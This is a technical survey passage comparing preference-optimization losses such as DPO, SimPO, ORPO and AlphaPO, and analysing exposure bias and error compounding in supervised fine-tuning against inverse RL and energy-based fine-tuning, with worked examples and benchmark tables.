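SimPO's margin γ moves the solution further. Meng and colleagues show that DPO already contains a margin, equal to β times the difference between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities under the reference. In the example it is 0.1 if answer 1 wins and −0.1 if answer 2 wins. SimPO replaces it with a constant that always favors the winner, which no reference model could produce if each answer sometimes beats the other. Suppose people prefer AA to AB 75 percent of the time. Fitting this comparison alone gives a reward difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 without a margin and 1.78 with γ = 1, which exaggerates the preference.

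### The odds in ORPO

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) writes ORPO's odds with the probability of the whole answer, π. The log-odds would then hardly differ from the log-probability, because 1 − π is almost exactly 1 for any long text. For answer 1, the log-odds would be −7.9997 instead of −8. The odds have an effect only because ORPO uses P, which stays at moderate values such as 0.45.

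Hong and colleagues use an odds ratio instead of a probability ratio for stability. They argue that a probability ratio pushes the rejected answers down too hard while the model is still learning the task. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the odds do not come from an RL objective in the way the log-ratio does.

The odds still correspond to some RL problem, like the f-divergence scores, because any score that rises with π(y) is the derivative of some convex penalty. For whole-answer odds, the penalty is the sum of π log π + (1 − π) log(1 − π) over all answers, but for ORPO's own odds it has no comparably simple form. Almost any score corresponds to an RL problem in this way, so the correspondence is no reason to prefer one score over another. SimPO's penalty is merely closer to a familiar one than ORPO's is, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls SimPO more principled.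 ORPO's SFT term changes the optimum further, because it pulls the model toward the distribution of winning answers.

### The results from 2024

Hong and colleagues trained models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters. On a dialogue dataset, a reward model preferred ORPO's answers to DPO's 41.7 percent of the time at 125 million parameters, 49.4 percent at 350 million and 70.9 percent at 1.3 billion. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, won 71.8 percent of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval after ORPO and 50.6 percent after SFT and DPO. The DPO baseline may have been weak, because the same recipe on Llama-2-7B produced output that the researchers could not evaluate. ORPO's answers to a single prompt were more alike than DPO's.

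Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO, ORPO and six other methods in four settings. The "base" models had only a public SFT stage, while the "instruct" models were released chat models that were then trained on comparisons between their own answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and the average answer length.

| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO | DPO length | SimPO length |
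|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 1,477 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 1,808 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 1,585 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 | 1,883 | 1,825 |

SimPO also beat DPO on Arena-Hard, by 1.2 to 7.5 points, but Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, and SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings. When a stronger reward model labeled the training pairs for Llama-3 instruct, SimPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO. Without the correction, both methods scored 47.5%.

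Length normalization mattered most. Without it, SimPO's score on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the output became long and repetitive. Long answers usually have a lower total log-probability, so when the preferred answer is longer, training has to inflate its probability a great deal. Meng and colleagues explain that this inflation carries over to new text. Setting the margin to zero lowered the score less, to 16.8.

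Their most informative test adds length normalization to DPO and keeps the reference model. This raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0 on the Mistral base model, close to SimPO's score, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 on the instruct model. So most of SimPO's gain on the base model probably came from normalization rather than from removing the reference model. Meng and colleagues note that preferred and rejected responses differed more in length in the base model's data.

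Dropping the reference model saves a modest amount of computation and memory. SimPO cut run time by about 20 percent and peak memory by about 10 percent compared with a standard DPO implementation. According to a footnote in the SimPO paper, DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if it ran the reference model separately. ORPO needs two forward passes for each pair, while DPO needs four.

### Later comparisons and variants

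Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned many such methods under one protocol. They started each method from an SFT model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. They tested Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on summaries and general chat, repeated the chat tests with Mistral-7B, and added math problems with Qwen 2.5. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Whether a loss compares two answers or treats each one separately mattered more than whether it uses log-ratios or odds.

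This conflicts with SimPO's lead of four to six points in 2024. Meng and colleagues also tuned their baselines, but they tried only three values of β for DPO, so a less thorough search may explain part of the lead.

The same study moved ORPO's SFT into a separate stage and multiplied the log-odds by a temperature, and both changes helped. Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected that ORPO's SFT term is redundant because expanding the odds term already produces −log P(y_w). But the expansion also contains a term that can cancel it. Probabilities of 0.01 for the winner and 0.001 for the loser give about the same odds loss as 0.9 and 0.47, so the odds term alone does not keep the winner likely.

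That weakness has a name, likelihood displacement. Training on comparisons often lowers the probability of both answers, the loser's faster, and the lost probability goes to other answers that may be worse than either. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, try to control it by changing the shape of SimPO's reward:

r(y) = (β/α) ( 1 − P(y)^(−α) )

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's reward. The reward's gradient with respect to log P is βP^(−α), so a positive α gives more weight to answers with low P. For a single pair, Gupta and colleagues derive which values of α make the winner's probability rise. The reward still increases with P, so AlphaPO ranks answers as SimPO does and prefers answer 2 in the example.

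AlphaPO worked best with a slightly positive α. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 scores were 39.2 for DPO, 42.1 for SimPO and 45.4 for AlphaPO. On Arena-Hard they were 34.1, 32.8 and 34.6, so AlphaPO had almost no advantage over DPO there. AlphaPO includes SimPO as a special case and has one more setting to tune, so the search alone should produce some improvement, especially if the same benchmark is used for tuning and for the reported result. Gupta and colleagues also found that a larger margin γ makes answers longer, even with length normalization.

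### What keeps the model near its start

No term in SimPO's loss refers to the original model, yet Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small KL divergence from it. They credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. Training also lasts for only one pass over the data. Their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school math | General knowledge |
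|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The highest chat score came with a loss of 21 points in math. Gemma-2-9B showed no such trade-off, and the reason is unclear. Adding an SFT term to SimPO, as in ORPO, recovered 8 points on a related math test but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4.

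Gupta and colleagues likewise found that SimPO and AlphaPO stay close to the starting model, and they recommend stopping training early. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes dropping a fixed reference as a trade-off, because the reference anchors the model but may suit the data badly, and without it the model is freer but its reward can drift.

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus can replace the reference when the model trains on its own answers. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using a separate reward model's score minus (β/|y|) log π as the reward. Maximizing this reward is the RL problem behind SimPO's reward, apart from the small bonus for short answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model over-optimized the reward, whatever the size of the entropy bonus, while RL with a KL penalty stayed stable. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved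 on SFT, but it did equally well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat SFT, even at half that rate. Each run used a single random seed, so the differences between model sizes may be chance.

They suggest that SimPO avoids these failures because it learns from a fixed set of answers and has a target margin. Of the two, the fixed data seem the more likely explanation. In online training, the model can produce strange text that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty discourages such text because the reference model would rarely write it, whereas an entropy bonus rewards an answer more the less likely it is.

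## Behavioral cloning and errors that build up over a long text

SimPO and ORPO learn from fixed texts, as SFT does, but a model in use continues text it wrote itself. If it makes a mistake early, it chooses every later token in a context that may be unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and it is a common argument for RL and inverse RL, which train on the model's own answers.

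The mismatch arises because SFT (behavioral cloning, in RL terms) uses teacher forcing, which trains the model only on contexts that the demonstrators produced. In the two-token example, only two demonstrations begin with B, so the model learns what follows B from those two alone. If the model started half its answers with B, the second token in half its answers would depend on those two demonstrations.

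### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell gave the classical analysis in 2010, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) review it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Suppose a text has T tokens, the expert always makes the same choice in the same context, and the model differs from the expert with probability ε whenever the preceding text is the expert's.

The first mistake then falls on token t with probability at most ε. In the worst case the model never recovers, so that token and all the later ones are bad, which makes T − t + 1 bad tokens. Adding up over all positions gives an expected total of at most

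ε ( T + (T − 1) + … + 1 ) = ε T(T + 1)/2

Doubling the length roughly quadruples this bound. Ross and Bagnell found a three-state decision process in which the total error does grow quadratically. If the model always recovered at the next token, the expected number of bad tokens would be only εT. If the text earns a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, the expected drop in score is also at most about εT, because the score can fall only when the model makes a mistake.

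### The loss of a whole text

The quadratic bound takes the error per token as given, whereas SFT minimizes the sum of the log losses over the whole text. If the expert writes one particular text and the model's total loss on it is L, the model writes exactly that text with probability e^(−L). A total loss of 0.1 means a 90.5 percent chance of reproducing the text, whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand. Although the loss is computed with teacher forcing, it gives the exact probability that the model would write the whole text without help.

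The table applies this to the worst case, where the model never recovers from a mistake.

| Length T | Error per token ε | Total loss L | Chance of no mistake | Expected bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 36.8% | 368 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 48 |

A text ten times as long has about 75 times as many bad tokens if the error per token stays the same, but only ten times as many if the total loss stays the same. In the second case, the chance of a perfect text does not change either. The quadratic bound and the length-free guarantee are therefore both correct, and the practical question is whether the total loss grows with length.

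Foster and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. They measure the distance between two distributions over whole texts, p and q, by the squared Hellinger distance:

D²(p, q) = Σ_y ( √p(y) − √q(y) )²

It ranges from 0 to 2, and is 0.146 between the demonstration frequencies and the reference model in the two-token example. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same context, Foster and colleagues prove that the model's expected reward is at most 4R·D² below the expert's, where R is the largest total reward a text can earn. The text's length does not appear separately in the bound.

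The proof compares the model and the expert up to the first point where they disagree. Until then both have written the same text, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same on the expert's texts, which SFT uses, as on the model's own texts, which determine its performance. Later mistakes can make a bad text worse, but no text can lose more than R in total reward.

The theorem holds for any decision process, so it also covers an agent whose tools return random results.

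### What keeps the total loss small

The theorem is useful only if SFT makes D² small. Foster and colleagues assume that the set of candidate policies contains the expert. If there are N candidates and n demonstrations, the shortfall is then at most

8R log(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.085 at any length.

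But the number of candidates may depend on the length. If the model had to learn a separate rule for each of 100 positions, with 1,000 possibilities for each, there would be 1,000^100 candidates, and the same guarantee would require about 66 times as many demonstrations. If every token also carried its own reward, R would grow with T too, and the bound would be quadratic in T again. Foster and colleagues think the more favorable case applies to transformers because they use the same parameters at every position.

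Training also has to get close to the minimum loss. If it stops with an average total loss η above the minimum, the bound grows in proportion to Rη. Because η is summed over a whole text, an excess of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

People sometimes answer the same prompt differently, which weakens the result further. The shortfall then shrinks in general like 1/√n instead of 1/n, though it still does not depend on length if the total reward has a fixed range. If every token can receive a reward, learning a useful policy can take a number of demonstrations proportional to T², even when all positions share one rule.

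This last limit also applies to algorithms that can query the expert during training. DAgger, the best known of these, lets the model act and then has the expert give the correct actions for the states the model reached. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no such method can improve on their guarantees for SFT.

They also construct cases where asking the expert does help. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can make up for any first one. A writer's opening phrases might be like this if any opening can lead to a correct answer. SFT has to learn the whole pattern of openings, while DAgger only has to learn how to continue from whatever the model wrote.

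The experiments support the theory for control tasks. Foster and colleagues varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, rescaling the total reward. The gap between the learned policy and the expert stayed about the same, and in the game it shrank slightly.

The results on their language task were less favorable. A small GPT-2 model learned to close three kinds of bracket in the right order from the outputs of an expert with the same architecture. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the learner made more errors on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues trained a separate expert for each length, and they attribute the extra errors to the expert having to be a more complicated function for longer sequences. As evidence, they show that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices also grew with length. Their explanation is plausible,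 but this product is an indirect measure of complexity. The explanation also means that the theorem is of little use for tasks that become harder as they become longer, which probably include much of what people want from long texts.

### When no candidate matches the expert

Real models do not match their demonstrators exactly, and here length comes back in. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the model that an algorithm learns with the best model in its class. They look for the smallest factor C for which

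D²(learned model, expert) ≤ C · D²(best model in the class, expert) + a term that vanishes with more data

They show that for SFT, C can grow in proportion to T, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

For example, suppose 99 percent of demonstrations are a good answer made only of A's and one percent are a corrupted answer made only of B's. Suppose also that the model must draw every token independently, with the same probability b of writing B. One token in a hundred in the data is a B, so SFT sets b to 0.01. If answers are 100 tokens long, the SFT model writes the good answer only 37 percent of the time. Setting b to 0.00001 would produce the good answer 99.9 percent of the time.

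| Length | D² for SFT (b = 0.01) | D² for b = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.108 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.796 | 0.011 |

SFT selects the worse model because log loss has no upper limit. The better model's loss on the corrupted answer is 1,151 nats, which outweighs its improvement on all the good answers even though the corrupted answer makes up only one percent of the data. A model that conditioned on its preceding tokens would avoid the problem, since it could continue writing B after the first B.

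A different estimator picks the better model from the same data. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, which compares every candidate with every rival on whole texts. If x is the ratio of the candidate's probability for a text to the rival's, the text counts against the candidate by

τ(x) = ( √(1/x) − 1 ) / ( √(1/x) + 1 )

This score always lies between −1 and 1, so no single text can dominate the average. Comparing b = 0.00001 with b = 0.01 at length 100 gives a good answer a score of −0.246 and a corrupted one a score of 1. The average is −0.233, which favors the better model. With −log x in place of τ, the average is +5.9, which favors the SFT solution.

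Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C that does not depend on the length of the text. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to stop the error from growing with length, without the learner generating any text of its own. But the method is impractical for a large model, because it requires minimizing over candidates and maximizing over rivals, with an objective that includes a product of probability ratios over the whole text.

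More practical changes to SFT help less. Plain SFT can fail completely if the model gives some demonstrated token a probability near zero. When a small student model learns from a large teacher whose probabilities are available, Rohatgi and colleagues avoid this by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. They also train several models on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them, which takes little compute. With these changes, C still grows roughly in proportion to T.

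They then prove that no method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each token can avoid this growth. The proof concerns models with separate parameters for each position, which transformers don't have. In its worst case, the best model's D² is 2^(−T), so for a text of 100 tokens even an error 100 times as large would be about 10^(−28). The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but it does not show that the growth would make a language model noticeably worse.

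They also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of T for models that apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. With only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce C to about T/K for any fixed K, though a larger K requires more computation. The hardness result does not rule out an efficient algorithm that achieves a factor such as √T.

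### Early attempts to train on generated text

Researchers tried to close the gap between training and use well before large language models. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, sometimes replaces the true preceding tokens with the model's own during training but keeps the original next token as the target.

This changes the optimum. In the two-token example, suppose training always puts the model's own first token before the second token of a randomly chosen demonstration. The two tokens are then unrelated. Seven of the ten demonstrations end in A, so the model learns to write A 70 percent of the time after either token, whereas the demonstrators wrote A 75 percent of the time after an A and 50 percent of the time after a B. The model therefore copies the demonstrators less accurately than an SFT model would, even though it was trained on its own text.

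Other groups, including Ranzato and colleagues in 2016, trained models with both the next-token loss and policy-gradient updates on complete generated sequences.

### Evidence that errors build up in text

Braverman and colleagues (2019) had language models generate long texts and measured the average entropy of the next-token distribution at each position (cited in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026). This entropy should stay stable if generated text has the same distribution as real text, but it rose steadily, even for models with a low loss on real text.

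Jelassi and colleagues instead measure the problem with a feature-matching loss. They feed each text through a frozen copy of the original model and record the copy's internal activations, a long list of numbers φ. The loss is the squared distance between the average φ of continuations from the model being tested and the average φ of the true ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B after SFT on programming problems, the loss grew with the length of the continuation.

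Part of this growth would occur even in a perfect model. Each context usually comes with just one true continuation, so the measured loss also includes the natural variation among true continuations. If φ were simply the number of A's in the two-token example, a perfect model would have a measured loss of 0.16 after one token and 0.45 after two. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper but don't estimate how much of the increase it explains. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), their post about the same work, they attribute the steady increase to "a genuine calibration failure" without this qualification. Comparing two models at the same length avoids this problem because the variation among true continuations is the same for both.

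### Energy-based fine-tuning

Their training method, energy-based fine-tuning, reduces the feature-matching loss directly. The model writes several short continuations of a true text. Each continuation ŷ receives the reward

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the model's continuations)

where y is the true continuation. The first term rewards similarity to the true text, and the second penalizes similarity to what the model already tends to write. If φ just recorded which of the four answers occurred in the two-token example, the average reward under the reference model would be 0.7 for AA, −0.1 for AB and −0.3 for each of the others. At the SFT solution all four rewards would be zero, so both methods would have the same optimum.

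This is close to the original idea of inverse RL, which also matched average features. Jelassi and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty toward a reference model, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, but they leave the penalty out of their experiments.

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 100,000 programming problems with solutions. RL used unit tests as its reward, while energy-based fine-tuning used only the solutions.

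| | Original model | SFT | RL with unit tests | Energy-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, greedy decoding (%) | 48.4 | 48.3 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| Solved within 16 attempts (%) | 71.5 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Next-token loss on new data | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |

On raw code without tests, energy-based fine-tuning raised greedy accuracy to 54.8 percent, compared with 50.4 for SFT. On translation with Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 0.725 on the quality measure COMET, compared with 0.717 for SFT and 0.697 for RL. RL reached 0.724 when it started from an SFT model, but energy-based fine-tuning then reached 0.734.

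Surprisingly, SFT did worse than energy-based fine-tuning on the next-token loss, even though SFT minimizes that loss. Adding the SFT loss to the energy-based objective helped, but the next-token loss fell to about 0.25 even without it. Jelassi and colleagues explain that a rescaled version of their loss approximates the SFT loss when the model is close to the data. That would explain why the two methods agree, but not why energy-based fine-tuning does better. The difference more likely comes from how training proceeds or how well the model generalizes to new problems. All methods made two passes over the data, but energy-based fine-tuning did much more computation in each pass, so it would be useful to compare it with SFT given an equal amount of computation.

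The experiments are also weak evidence about long texts. During training, each generated continuation had only eight tokens and followed real text, so the model never had to recover from a mistake made more than eight tokens earlier. The advantage in feature matching nevertheless grew on longer continuations. Replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones hurt results only modestly, which suggests that the method does not depend heavily on the features capturing meaning.

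### Failures of planning

A model can also fail because it never learns a crucial early choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that teacher forcing causes such failures because, by its nature, it does not carry information about later tokens back to earlier ones.

A maze illustrates the concern. Suppose five corridors of ten rooms each leave the start, only one leads to the exit, and the demonstrations list the rooms on the correct route. With teacher forcing, the model always sees the true previous room, so it can predict nine of the ten rooms by following the corridor. Only the first room requires working out which corridor leads to the exit. A model that follows corridors perfectly but guesses the first room at random gets 92 percent of tokens right on the demonstrations, but finds the exit only 20 percent of the time when it writes its own route.

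Blondel and colleagues reply that the problem is reaching the minimum, not the objective. In the maze, the guessing model has a total loss of log 5 ≈ 1.61, and only a model that chooses the right corridor reaches zero. They cite Frydenlund (2024), which traces the planning failures to misleading shortcuts that a model learns when it has too little supervision.

The reply is right about the minimum, but a developer whose model guesses still has a problem. Two objectives with the same minimum can differ greatly in how easily training reaches it, so the choice of objective may still matter.

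Training on the model's own routes may not solve this particular problem. The demonstration already contains the correct first room, while a reward for finding the exit shows only whether the model's guess was right. RL might help in another way, by rewarding a model that writes out the ends of the corridors before it answers, a step the demonstrations never included.

### Whether inverse RL has to beat SFT

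The argument for inverse RL is that it generates text with the current model and trains the model to reduce the differences between this text and the demonstrations. SFT trains only on the demonstrations, so its training data never includes the model's own mistakes. This difference could help inverse RL on long texts, but it may not guarantee better results.

The return decomposition shows that, for plain text, maximum-entropy inverse RL and maximum likelihood have the same loss over the same policies, even though only inverse RL samples from the model during training. So if the SFT solution makes errors that build up over a long text, the inverse-RL solution does too.

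For example, suppose inverse RL is applied to the corrupted answers with a reward proportional to the number of B's. It generates texts, counts the B's, and adjusts the reward until the average count matches that of the demonstrations, which contain one B per hundred tokens. The result is b = 0.01, as in SFT, so the model still writes the good answer 37 percent of the time at length 100.

Theoretical results also gave no reason to prefer inverse RL before this equivalence was clear. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that earlier error bounds for inverse RL grew quadratically with length, although one might expect stronger guarantees because inverse RL can use the decision process.

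A method that trains on its own samples can still do better if it minimizes a different divergence. In the example, minimizing the reverse KL would give b = 0, because the demonstrators never mix A's and B's in one answer and the reverse KL heavily penalizes texts they would never write. The model would then write the good answer every time. The gain comes from the choice of divergence, and the samples are a practical way to estimate it. The ρ-estimator reaches nearly the same model without such samples.

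Inverse RL can also outperform SFT by restricting the reward to something simpler than the policy, or if networks learn to recognize good answers more easily than to write them. Neither advantage depends on errors building up, so a gain over SFT is not by itself evidence of exposure bias. If exposure bias caused the gain, the gain should grow with text length when task difficulty stays the same, and shrink if SFT uses a network large enough to fit the demonstrators.
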